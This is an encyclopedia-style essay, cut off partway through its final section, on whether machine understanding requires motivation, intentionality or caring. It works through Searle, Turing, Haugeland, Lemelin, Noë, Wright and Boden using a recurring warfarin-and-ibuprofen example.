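# Motivation and intentionality as tests of machine understanding

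## What is being judged when a machine is said to understand

Machine understanding, a topic in philosophy and computer science, concerns whether a system that handles language or another task correctly also grasps what the task is about. The dispute goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's work around 1950. It intensified with large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to continue text and usually trained further to converse, reason or use tools. LLMs now pass examinations, write software and answer medical questions, all of which people once took as proof of understanding. Some philosophers say that LLMs still understand nothing because they have no desires, while others say that understanding is just the ability to do such tasks well.

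Suppose a woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an LLM-based health service whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The system replies that the combination raises her risk of bleeding and that she should ask her pharmacist about another painkiller. The advice is correct, but did the system understand her?

Someone who asks whether a machine understands may be asking about competence, the ability to do a task well, whatever produces that ability. They may instead be asking about intentionality, which is whether anything inside the system is about warfarin or a patient in the way that a doctor's belief would be. Or they may be asking about motivation, which is whatever determines which outcomes a system pursues and how strongly. In that case, the issue is whether the system has the patient's safety as a goal (an outcome that its behaviour is organised to bring about),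 or has any goal at all.

Wanting to help someone and having thoughts about her condition are separate from giving her the right advice. The leaflet in the warfarin box carries the same warning, and nobody supposes that the leaflet wants anything. The woman's brother may badly want her to be well, think often about her knee, and still recommend ibuprofen, which is dangerous to take with warfarin.

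### Intentionality

"Intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere* and suggests a mind pointing at things. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry separates three theses in his text. The first is that mental states such as believing, loving and desiring point at things other than themselves. The second is that these things have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence". Interpreters disagree about whether he meant that the objects exist inside the mind or that they need not exist at all, but the second reading at least describes a real feature of mental states, since a person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not exist. The third is that all mental states and only mental states have intentionality, which makes it the mark of the mental. Many philosophers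 now reject this third thesis, since a pain does not seem to be about anything, and a printed sentence is about something but is not a mental state.

Intentionality, the property of being about something, covers much more than intending. An intention is one kind of intentional state, the kind that leads to action. The belief that warfarin slows clotting is also an intentional state, though it involves no plan. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, counts beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states but excludes undirected anxiety and depression, which have no object.

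Elizabeth Anscombe's shopping list (1957) is the standard example of how beliefs and desires relate differently to the world. A detective follows a shopper who is carrying a list, and writes down what goes into the bag. If the bag doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake. If it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective must correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. A medical system might therefore have many states that match the facts about drug interactions, but none that has a patient's safety as a goal. A desire is always for something, so any system with desires has aboutness, but aboutness does not seem to require desire. Whether understanding requires desire is a separate question, and John Haugeland held that nothing understands unless it cares.

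Motivation is also broader than desire. Training that makes an LLM favour cautious answers over bold ones is motivation in the sense given above, and a person can accept this without thinking the model has any desires.

### Original and borrowed aboutness

The ink marks on the leaflet are about warfarin only because people wrote and read them. Searle, Haugeland and Jerry Fodor call this kind of aboutness, or intentionality, derived, and contrast it with the original intentionality of the minds it comes from. The question for the health service is whether its internal states have original intentionality. Searle says they do not, because whatever intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. He adds that we find it natural to say that a thermostat perceives the temperature, or that a door "knows" when to open, because tools extend our purposes.

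Daniel Dennett, best known for the intentional stance (predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires), rejects any sharp line between the two sorts of aboutness. He argues that original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection. If he is right, the doctor's thoughts about warfarin also get their content from a history, and the judge has to compare histories instead of looking for a special ingredient.

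Other philosophers have tried to identify the physical facts that would give a state its own content. Fred Dretske started from the idea that one thing carries information about another when it varies lawfully with it, as the height of a mercury column does with temperature. But a belief can be false, and lawful covariation leaves little room for falsehood. Ruth Millikan's account makes room for it by appealing to function. A heart is supposed to pump blood even when it fails to, because selection favoured hearts for pumping. In the same way, a state can misrepresent when it fails to do what selection shaped it to do. Tyler Burge objects that doing a biological job is practical success, which is different from being true.

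LLMs are hard to classify on Millikan's account. Training keeps whatever internal patterns improve the output, which looks much like selection. But engineers choose what counts as an improvement, which looks like designing a tool, whose functions come from its makers. I am not aware of any agreed way to decide which resemblance matters.

### The imitation game

In 1950 Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the judge. Turing asked whether a computer could play the man's part satisfactorily, with a human in the other part.

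This is a test of competence in which the judge has only the machine's answers to go on, but it is still a demanding test. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) draws attention to Turing's remark that examiners already use a one-player version, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An examiner of the health service would go on from ibuprofen to ask why the combination is dangerous, whether a single tablet matters, and what changes if the woman has a stomach ulcer. A memorised warning would not be enough to answer ten minutes of such questions.

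Rapaport thinks the question of whether LLMs have passed the Turing test is badly formed, because there are many Turing-style tests rather than a single one. He borrows Dennett's contrast between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An LLM in effect passes when an ordinary user chats with it and notices nothing odd, but the same model may well fail when an expert hunts for its weaknesses. Rapaport concludes that whether people take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is.

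That is a reasonable claim about the social effects of chatbots, but it is less useful for judging motivation. If the health service were organised to keep the woman talking, and gave good advice because that kept people talking, she would have the same impression of it today but might have reason to regret it later.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's 1980 paper focused on programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had built at Yale to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, even though that isn't stated in the story, and Schank's programs could draw the same sort of inference. Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story.

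He imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in batches of Chinese writing, together with rules in English for matching some symbols to others by their shapes alone. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another is a list of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* entry sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

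1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The example would work just as well with a subject other than the hamburger. If the people outside asked about warfarin and ibuprofen, Searle would give sound medical advice without knowing that it was about medicine or that it was advice.

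Critics of the argument most often attack the step from the man to the machine. The systems reply holds that Searle is only a part, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Jack Copeland replies that something within Searle might understand even so, just as modules in the brain solve equations that let a fielder catch a cricket ball. David Cole imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers would not be Searle's, so Cole argues that if anyone there understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, with beliefs and desires that come from the program and its database. Roger Penrose finds it very implausible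 that such a disembodied understanding could exist without affecting the operator's own consciousness.

As far as I can see, neither side wins outright. We would expect Searle not to understand Chinese even if a second mind were present, so his ignorance can't rule one out. But he is right that the defenders posit a second mind mainly because the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough for understanding is the question in dispute.

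Defenders of the robot reply concede more, granting that a computer shut in a room cannot know what its words mean. They propose to put it in a body with cameras and arms, so that it can learn about hamburgers by seeing and handling them. Searle notes that this concedes that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera and some he sends out move an arm, but he knows neither fact, so to him it is the same symbol shuffling as before. The part-and-whole worry returns here, because the robot reply credits understanding to the whole robot rather than to the person inside it.

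Searle's argument has less bearing on wanting than people often suppose. He does say that simulated love and pain are no more the real thing than a simulated rainstorm is wet, so he would presumably say the same of a health service's concern for its patient. But he nowhere argues that a system must want something in order to understand. On his account, the computer lacks the causal powers of a brain. The man in the room has wants of his own, perhaps for food, and some reason for following the rules, but these don't teach him Chinese. The example suggests that wants within a system are not enough for understanding if they have no connection with what the symbols mean. It leaves open whether wants with the right connection are necessary.

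### What "hard problem" means

When people call motivation and intentionality a hard problem for AI, they generally mean that no agreed behavioural test settles them. A system whose goal is the woman's safety could send her exactly the same message as a system with no goals. Searle's critics at Yale pointed out that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too. He replied that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out. He conceded that if a robot behaved like a human over a wide enough range, it would be rational to credit it with intentionality, but he thought that learning how it worked could overturn that judgement.

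David Chalmers's hard problem of consciousness is something else. Kuipers (2007), in *Sneaking Up On the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, a roboticist's account, keeps the issues apart:

| Problem | The question, in Kuipers's terms |
|---|---|
| Easy problem | What does consciousness do for us, and how does it work? |
| Intentionality problem | How can symbols inside a system refer to things outside it? |
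| Hard problem | Why does consciousness feel like anything at all? |

Kuipers says the easy problem may take decades, but researchers can state it and tell when they are making progress, whereas nobody can say what a solution to the hard problem would look like. He thinks humans share the intentionality problem with machines. Our brains receive only coded signals along nerve fibres, so he finds it as mysterious how our thoughts refer to the world as how a computer's symbols could. He and his colleagues built robots that began with uninterpreted sensors and motors and learned from experience to map their surroundings and track objects. Kuipers counts a robot as having created its own intentionality when its model fits the world well enough for it to act effectively.

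Searle could agree about everything a robot did and still deny that it understood, because he could imagine himself inside it, shuffling symbols without understanding them. Judging a system is "hard" in the sense that two informed people can agree on its behaviour and still disagree on the verdict. Motivation raises the same difficulty, although it has no row of its own in Kuipers's scheme.

Whether a judge can ignore feelings depends on how intentionality relates to consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that solving the problem of intentionality would not by itself solve the problem of consciousness. A minority hold that intentionality derives from consciousness. On that view, asking whether a machine's states are about anything also raises Chalmers's hard problem of consciousness.

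### Why good results no longer settle the dispute

For a long time the dispute mattered little in practice, because machines performed badly. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) recall that AI researchers used to agree that their systems did not understand, and took the systems' strange errors and poor generalisation as evidence. LLMs ended that consensus. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 51% of the 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

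More test results were unlikely to change either half's mind, and an example from Mitchell and Krakauer shows why. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. A research group then noticed that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped to predict which option was correct. When researchers altered the questions so that this cue no longer worked, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. A health service could in principle answer correctly in the same way, by having learned that the answer to questions containing "warfarin" is usually no. That shortcut is easy to catch, but Mitchell and Krakauer worry about subtler ones in models large enough to store far more correlations than a person could, which may make an exam that works well for people misleading for machines. They also suggest that if correlations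 on that scale produce abilities equal to ours, it may make more sense to call them a new, nonhuman form of understanding than to call them shortcuts.

AI's competence is now hard to deny. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, reports that PaperQA2, an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a task) that finds and synthesises scientific papers, reached 85.2% precision on a set of expert questions about the literature. Human experts at PhD level, who had the whole internet and up to a week for each set of questions, reached 73.8%. Lin also describes a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning that used GPT-4, now an old model. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional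 resources. In a follow-up trial on the same cases, the doctor and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

Lin attributes the difference between the trials to the workflow, since the model had not changed. This makes it hard to infer understanding from a score. A better procedure raised the score, but it would be odd to say that GPT-4 understood more medicine because someone changed the order in which people consulted it.

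Lin separates competence from agency, and argues that calling current LLMs artificial general intelligence already confuses the two. In Lin's view, LLMs have "functional understanding", meaning roughly that they can use information appropriately across tasks, but no unified beliefs or intentions. There is good evidence that they have functional understanding. They may also lack unified beliefs and intentions, but the scores cannot establish this, because a system could have a 16-point lead in diagnosis whether it was trying to identify the patient's illness or not trying to do anything.

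## Deciding whether understanding requires caring about anything

In 1979 the American philosopher John Haugeland published "Understanding Natural Language", in which he complained that computers don't give a damn. He thought this explained why they don't understand language, because a reader to whom nothing matters cannot understand a story, or even most conversation. A year later, Searle instead attributed the lack of understanding to computers not having the causal powers of a brain.

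Caring in Haugeland's sense is narrower than motivation. An LLM trained to be cautious has motivation, but Haugeland would ask whether anything that happens matters to the LLM itself.

He chose language as his test of intelligence because nobody can understand a text without understanding its topic. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, adds that he liked how easy the test is to apply. We give the candidate a text and see whether it can answer the questions that a competent person could answer from it.

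### Four kinds of holism

In this essay, holism is the idea that a reader can't work out what a passage means just by adding up the meanings of its words. Haugeland distinguishes four kinds of holism by what else the reader needs.

Intentional interpretation is holistic, meaning that we interpret patterns of behaviour rather than single acts. Suppose someone claims that an unfamiliar device is playing chess. She has to say what counts as its inputs and outputs, and give a consistent way of translating the outputs into moves. A sceptic can then play against it. The sceptic can learn almost nothing from a single output, because it makes sense as a queen move only if earlier outputs were the knight and bishop moves that led to this position. We interpret beliefs in the same way. The Lancaster notes give the example of someone lying in the middle of a road, who may be exhausted or protesting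 against lorries. We decide which by considering what else the person believes.

Common-sense holism concerns background knowledge. One of Haugeland's examples is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". Readers can't tell from the grammar whether the coat or the bathtub was wet, so they rely on what they know about coats. Another is "The box was in the pen", which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used in 1960 to show how hard machine translation would be. Boxes don't normally fit inside fountain pens, so readers take the pen to be an enclosure. In a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland pointed out that if the preceding sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen. A computer with a large store of facts has to find the relevant ones, and the number of combinations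 it might need to check grows explosively.

Situation holism concerns circumstances that a text never states. In one of Haugeland's examples, Khoja looks down a well one evening, sees the moon in it and decides to rescue it. He throws in a hook on a rope, which catches on a rock. When he pulls it free, he falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it there. The story doesn't mention a reflection. To follow it, the reader has to track both what happened and what Khoja thinks happened. The same is true of detective novels, since only the whole plot determines which earlier words were clues.

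Existential holism concerns the reader. Haugeland had a friend who kept a white rat, tame enough to follow her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly took down her jeans, pulled out the rat and got a round of applause. The story is funny mainly because she was embarrassed, and Haugeland says that only a being with a sense of itself that such incidents can compromise can feel embarrassment. He imagines translating the story into German, which has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful. He claims that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was.

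He gives two more examples of this kind, a joke and a fable by Aesop. In the joke, Ralph asks Lucifer why someone so brilliant and beautiful got thrown out of heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and tells Ralph to keep praising him. Hours later Ralph is bored and suggests they take turns, and Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said. The joke works on people who know the temptation to pass off something terrible as a small slip. In the fable, a farmer's son dies of a snakebite. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, the snake bites his animals, and the farmer finally offers peace. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail.

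### The premise that carries the weight

AI programs of the 1970s did badly at all of this, but Haugeland thought some of the failures were deeper than others. In the 2006 interview he said he didn't know whether any argument showed that finding the relevant knowledge was impossible in principle, but he was "quite confident" that computational machines could not take responsibility for what they value. A machine could in principle deal with the first three kinds of holism by having more knowledge or using it better, but it would need a self that could lose something to deal with the fourth. He was cautious even about this in 1979, when he wrote only that machines lack any personality "at present".

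LLMs now appear to satisfy all the conditions Haugeland set out for the first three, as Joseph Lemelin concedes in *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), an article in *Continental Philosophy Review* that defends Haugeland. When asked about the raincoat sentence, ChatGPT answered that the coat was wet, and explained that a wet bathtub would give no clear reason for leaving a coat in it. Lemelin also notes that the creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of similarly ambiguous sentences, accept that LLMs have beaten it.

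So if Haugeland's conclusion still holds, it has to hold because of existential holism. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding a story or a remark includes grasping what is funny, shameful or sad about it.
2. Most ordinary conversation has meanings of this kind.
3. Only a being that has something at stake itself can grasp such meanings.
4. Nothing is at stake for a computer.
5. So computers do not understand most ordinary conversation.

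Premise 1 is hard to deny, since someone who missed the embarrassment in the rat story would have missed the point. Haugeland allows exceptions to premise 2, such as chess, airline reservations and the analysis of mass spectra, but says that outside such cases ordinary conversations are "fraught with life and all its meanings". Checking whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin looks like an exception, but it no longer does if the woman adds that she has promised to dance at her son's wedding on Saturday. Premise 4 could be false of some future machine, but by premise 3 that machine would understand only because it had acquired a stake in something.

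The argument therefore depends on premise 3, which Haugeland supports mainly with the example of the translator. Taken as a prediction, the example implies that a translator with no sense of self would choose the wrong German word. An LLM today would very probably choose *verlegen*, which means embarrassed. Either the LLM has a sense of self or a translator doesn't need one, and the second is more plausible. People have written a lot about being embarrassed, and LLMs learn from it which words fit which occasions.

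A defender of Haugeland can still say that a candidate could translate correctly without grasping the embarrassment, just as someone who has never seen colours can learn that ripe tomatoes are red without knowing what red looks like. That position is coherent, but the translation example no longer supports it, and neither does Haugeland's own test of whether a text enables the candidate to answer a competent person's questions.

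The premise also requires less caring than people might expect. A translator needn't care about this woman or her rat, and at most the translator has to be capable of embarrassment.

### Caring as taking responsibility

Lemelin tries to give premise 3 better support by reading the 1979 essay alongside Haugeland's later work on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In that work, caring about something means taking responsibility for it.

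In the interview, Haugeland connects understanding to caring through original, or unborrowed, intentionality. A thought can be about something only if it can get that thing wrong. In science, experiments produce results and theories permit only some results, so the two can conflict. Haugeland argues that someone who didn't give a damn about such conflicts could not be a scientist, because the effort to resolve them drives research. Scientific claims would then be about the world only because some people care whether they are right.

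Lemelin's example is a biologist who studies cell division. Some of her responsibilities are ordinary, such as questioning a result that doesn't replicate. But the framework she works in could also be mistaken, and taking full responsibility means being prepared to give it up, even though her career and her sense of who she is depend on it. She risks a way of life rather than her biological survival, so this account differs from Margaret Boden's argument that goals depend on needs.

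Lemelin contrasts two accounts of understanding, using terms adapted from Matthew Boyle's work on human and animal perception. On an additive account, understanding is competence plus something extra. A sceptic who says that an LLM has everything except a sense of self holds this account, and so does an engineer who expects more parameters to produce understanding. On a transformative account, caring changes what the competence is. Lemelin argues that LLMs' and humans' abilities with language were never equivalent, so they share no part to which the missing piece could be added. He is replying to the many people who think that LLMs and humans both understand language, just as airplanes and birds both fly, though in different ways.

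His reason concerns time. The rules of chess are fixed in the present, we inherit common sense from the past, and following a mystery means anticipating what comes next. Heidegger thought that present, past and future depend on one another in human life, and he called their unity care. If Heidegger is right, an engineer cannot achieve the first three kinds of holism separately and then add the fourth.

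This describes human reading well. The biologist notices an odd result partly because of what her teachers taught her and partly because of what she hopes to find. But Lemelin's claim covers any intelligent system, natural or artificial, and finding these abilities together in people doesn't show that they must occur together in every system. He grants that the additive reading is empirically plausible, because LLM outputs are often indistinguishable from human ones.

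It would help to know what transformed competence can do that ordinary competence cannot. The best candidate is giving up a whole framework when it stops working, since a judge could at least look for that. But if a machine did this, a defender of the transformative account would have to credit it with caring or say that it had done something different from what the biologist does.

Haugeland's view of refusal raises a similar problem. He says that people can choose whether to follow a rule, while a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program. LLMs do refuse many requests, but he could say that they are only doing what they were trained to do. He considers the objection that a person who refuses for reasons of conscience is also following a higher-priority rule, and calls it "absurd, and even vile". This shows how much is at stake for him, but not where the comparison fails.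 A brain cannot refuse to obey physics either. The fair comparison is between a person and an LLM, since both respond to requests, or between a brain and a computer, since both are mechanisms.

Haugeland's account also leaves unclear who has to take responsibility. He says that original intentionality of the human kind requires the deeper sort of responsibility only "at least sometimes and in some people". A mediocre biologist who would never give up her framework presumably still understands cells, because she belongs to a discipline in which others would give it up. If so, it is unclear why an LLM that works in the same discipline could not benefit in the same way. Haugeland could say that the LLM's understanding would be borrowed, like the intentionality of the leaflet in the warfarin box, but he would have to explain why the biologist's is not.

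### Thinking as resistance

In *Rage against the machine* (2024), the Berkeley philosopher Alva Noë reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He holds that to think is to resist, and that no machine resists anything. People are always disturbed by something, he argues, and without that irritation there would be no goals, language or care.

Noë's main example is the piano. The instrument is built around a musical culture's ideas about notes and intervals, and a learner has to train her hands to fit it. She never fits perfectly, and Noë thinks music comes out of the struggle. Conversation is similar, because people ask each other what they mean and object to each other's words, and the language changes as a result. Even games involve more than rules and scores. A child at a chess tournament may be so anxious that she feels sick, and Noë says human games would not be recognisable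 as such without that possibility. He thinks Turing hid this by replacing speech with typed messages and treating conversation as a game with a clear winner.

The complaint about typing has lost some force now that people speak to AI systems, although Noë could say that a digitised voice still leaves out bodies and shared circumstances. He also says that computers make no new games. Taken literally, that is doubtful, because anyone can ask an LLM for a board game and get one that nobody has played before. His point is more plausible if it means that the LLM had no use for the game, whereas a child makes up new rules because the old ones bore her.

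Noë therefore requires more than resistance in a machine's behaviour. If a health service asked the woman to clarify a badly worded question, it would be doing what he says speakers do, but he would deny that the misunderstanding bothered it. The disagreement is again about whether anything matters to the machine. Noë's examples describe difficulty that humans experience, but they don't provide a way to check whether a machine experiences it.

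### The case that competence is enough

People who think understanding doesn't require caring start from how we ordinarily use the word. Unlike a child who has only memorised the examples, a child who understands fractions can halve a recipe, spot a mistake in someone else's working, and solve a kind of problem she hasn't seen before. Her teacher judges whether she understands fractions without asking whether she cares about them. On this view, understanding is competence that a person can use and transfer to new cases, and it comes in degrees.

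The British philosopher Michael Dummett thought that if a Martian learned to speak English, or a robot behaved in all the ways that are essential to a speaker, we would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of what the words mean as we have with a human speaker, even if its internal workings were entirely different. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, interviewed for Brain Inspired's *Understanding in Machines and Humans*, also has an account on which understanding doesn't depend on subjective awareness. He and his colleagues have begun work on a possible common benchmark for people and machines. *Machine understanding*, a review article by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes LLMs as appearing to possess some understanding of language.

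Even if understanding doesn't require caring about anything, machines may still lack it. Michael Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, connects understanding with skill, which people can learn and have some control over using. He concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding.

In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the journalist Robert Wright proposes that a system understands when its information-processing structures are functionally comparable to those critical to understanding in a human brain. He leaves aside whether the system experiences understanding, since we have no way to find out.

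Wright's main evidence is how LLMs represent words. During training, an LLM assigns each word a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. He illustrates this with a map of animals that has only two dimensions, lethality and speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distance between two animals is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

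- rattlesnake to scorpion: √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2
- rattlesnake to tiger: √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3

The rattlesnake is therefore closer in meaning to the scorpion than to the tiger, at least on these two dimensions. A real LLM uses thousands of dimensions without neat labels, but words that are close together still tend to have similar meanings. Wright argues that this gives LLMs semantics, which Searle said computers lacked. He answers the objection that the map relates words only to other words by pointing out that many LLMs now also process images. Such a system can identify an apple through a phone camera and suggest desserts to make with it.

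He claims only that LLMs have key elements of understanding. He mentions an LLM that could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. That was an early failure, but it is a good example of competence that doesn't transfer.

Wright's map helps to explain how an LLM can choose the right German word for "sheepish" without ever having blushed. But his definition is compatible with Haugeland's view, because it refers to whatever structures are critical to understanding in the human brain. Haugeland denied that cognition and emotion can be separated when people understand language. If the parts of the brain that make things matter to us are among the critical structures, an LLM without anything comparable falls short by Wright's own standard. Wright leaves caring off his list of elements but doesn't argue for the omission.

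### A chatbot that passes every test

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, suspect that much of this debate is about the meaning of the word "understand". They imagine Z, a chatbot that runs on ordinary hardware and whose code, training data and weights anyone can inspect. Z excels on every existing language benchmark and any future test, but it seems to have no subjective experience. They ask whether Z understands.

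Those who say a model can understand a task without being conscious are using what Goldstein and Stanovsky call functional understanding, which requires only that the model perform at least as well as a human expert. Those who say it can't are using conscious understanding, which also requires that there is something it is like to be the model.

Both definitions have awkward results. The functional definition implies that chess engines understand chess. Goldstein and Stanovsky accept this, and note that researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence for nearly 50 years before moving on to Go. Under the conscious definition, no performance test could show that a machine understands, so they suggest turning to neuroscience, where researchers are looking for the brain activity that accompanies experience.

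Some readers will want to know how Z works before they answer. If Z looked up stored replies in a vast table, they would say it didn't understand, however well it scored. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that such a Z is impossible, because language allows infinitely many meaningful texts and a finite machine can store only some of them. But people can read only texts of limited length, and in principle a table could cover all of those. In practice, a table covering even short conversations would be far too large to build, so any real machine with Z's abilities would have to produce its answers some other way.

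The thought experiment doesn't quite capture Haugeland's position, because caring and having experiences are different conditions. A being might have experiences, such as patches of colour, without anything mattering to it. Perhaps something could also matter to a being that felt nothing, although Haugeland's examples of guilt and embarrassment make that hard to imagine. If we separate the two conditions, there are four versions of Z:

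| Version of Z | Functional understanding | Conscious understanding | Understanding in Haugeland's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, no caring | Yes | No | No |
| Experience, no caring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caring, no experience | Yes | No | Yes, if such a being is possible |
| Experience and caring | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge who learned that a chatbot was conscious would therefore still not know whether Haugeland would credit it with understanding.

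### The doctor who has stopped caring

A doctor with twenty years of experience might stop caring whether her patients get better and get through the day by thinking about her pension, yet still diagnose as well as ever. When a patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, the doctor tells the patient not to take it, asks about stomach trouble and recommends another painkiller. It would be strange to say that the doctor no longer understands warfarin.

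A defender of Haugeland can point out that the doctor still cares about something. She wants her pension and doesn't want to be sued, and premise 3 requires only that she has something at stake. This saves the premise, but concern about a pension has nothing to do with blood clotting, so it is hard to see how it could turn her knowledge of clotting into understanding. Lemelin would say that without caring, there would be no patients or drugs for her at all, but that repeats the transformative account, and the doctor's case gives no independent reason to accept it.

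Another answer is that she cared when she learned medicine, and still relies on what she learned then. But if past caring is enough, someone could argue that an LLM also benefits from past caring, because it learned from doctors who cared about their patients. The defender would then have to say that the caring must be the system's own, and explain why that matters when the resulting knowledge is the same.

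The defender might also predict that a doctor who doesn't care will get worse at her job, since she may not follow up a test result that doesn't fit or keep up with new research. This is plausible, and it gives a hospital good reason to worry about her. But it makes caring a cause of competence, so the hospital can check her competence directly, and a machine might get the same persistence from its training.

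The case becomes harder if an illness has taken away all her concerns, including concern for herself, but she still answers medical questions correctly. People who think competence is enough for understanding will say that she understands the questions. Haugeland's defenders could say that she still has the capacity to care but doesn't use it. If so, her case can't show that a machine that never had this capacity understands. It does show that a person can understand a disease without caring about the patient who has it.

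Understanding the patient differs from understanding the drug interaction. When the woman mentions her son's wedding, the doctor knows what missing the dance would mean to her, because the doctor has had hopes of her own. The woman's brother, who wrongly recommends ibuprofen, knows it too. An LLM might reply more kindly than either of them, and many people would still feel that something was missing. Haugeland's argument is more persuasive about the disappointment than about the drug interaction. The feeling that something is missing might just reflect what we already believe about machines, but it doesn't arise at all with the drug interaction.

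### Human level and human kind

"Human-level" normally describes results. A chess program reached human level when it could beat good players, and it didn't have to feel anything about the game to qualify. Whether a machine's understanding is of the human kind depends on how it produces its results, or on whether they matter to it. A machine could therefore have human-level understanding that is not of the human kind, unless only the human kind deserves to be called understanding.

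Haugeland and Lemelin think that only something that cares can understand. Their opponents disagree about how closely a system must resemble a human to understand. For Dummett, a Martian could understand whatever its internal workings. Wright requires structures comparable to those in a human brain, so a Martian that answered every question perfectly by unfamiliar means might pass Dummett's test and fail Wright's. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) investigates where LLMs' internal structures are comparable to human understanding and where they diverge from it.

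Martin Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, uses understanding in generative AI as a test case for how a concept moves from one setting to another. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he defends a pluralist but not relativist view, in which a word may have more than one legitimate use, but not just any use. People extended the word "fly" to airplanes, for example. When we say that a doctor understands our problem, we usually expect her to explain it, handle an unusual version of it and care how it turns out. We can apply the first two expectations to a machine without much trouble, but we may have to drop the third.

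We have some reason to be suspicious of requirements that happen to exclude machines. Larry Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, finds it ironic that philosophers once denied minds to animals because animals couldn't do things like mathematics, and now deny them to machines because machines lack the emotions and senses that we share with animals. Haugeland published his requirement when computers still couldn't tell whether the raincoat or the bathtub was wet, so he, at least, didn't invent it to exclude successful machines.

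The kind of understanding a judge should ask for depends on the job. A hospital that wants a system to answer questions about warfarin doesn't need to find out whether the system cares about anything. If the hospital wants the system to sit with frightened patients at night in place of a nurse, it has more reason to ask, because some of those patients will want a companion that cares what happens to them.

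## Deciding whether goals require needs or feelings

Haugeland thought that nothing matters to computers, but he said little about what a machine would have to be like for something to matter to it. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave a more definite answer in *Robot says* (2018), an essay for the magazine Aeon. She argues that computers lack needs, cravings and desires, and that making them more intelligent won't give them any.

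The essay begins with Henry James's story *The Beast in the Jungle*. John Marcher believes that something sets him apart from other people, and it turns out to be that nobody has ever really mattered to him, including the friend he has treated considerately for years. His behaviour gives little sign of this. Boden says that AI systems resemble him because nothing matters to them. Marcher has the usual human needs, so his case also shows that having needs isn't enough to make someone care about another person.

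### Goals that are empty of feeling

Boden traces what people care about back to what they need. She takes her list of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 ranked them from food, warmth and sleep, through safety, love and esteem, to self-fulfilment. Strictly, a need is a condition that a system must meet to go on existing. Maslow's list is broader, since people can survive without love, though unhappily. A man in a baker's queue may want rye bread because he is hungry, or to use in a still life or a religious ritual. Boden thinks that even the two less practical goals rest on needs, through his other goals and his culture.

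Her argument about machines goes roughly as follows:

1. A system cares about its goals only if they grow, directly or indirectly, out of its needs.
2. Only systems that exist autonomously have needs, and these are living organisms.
3. Computers are not living organisms.
4. So computers don't care about their goals.

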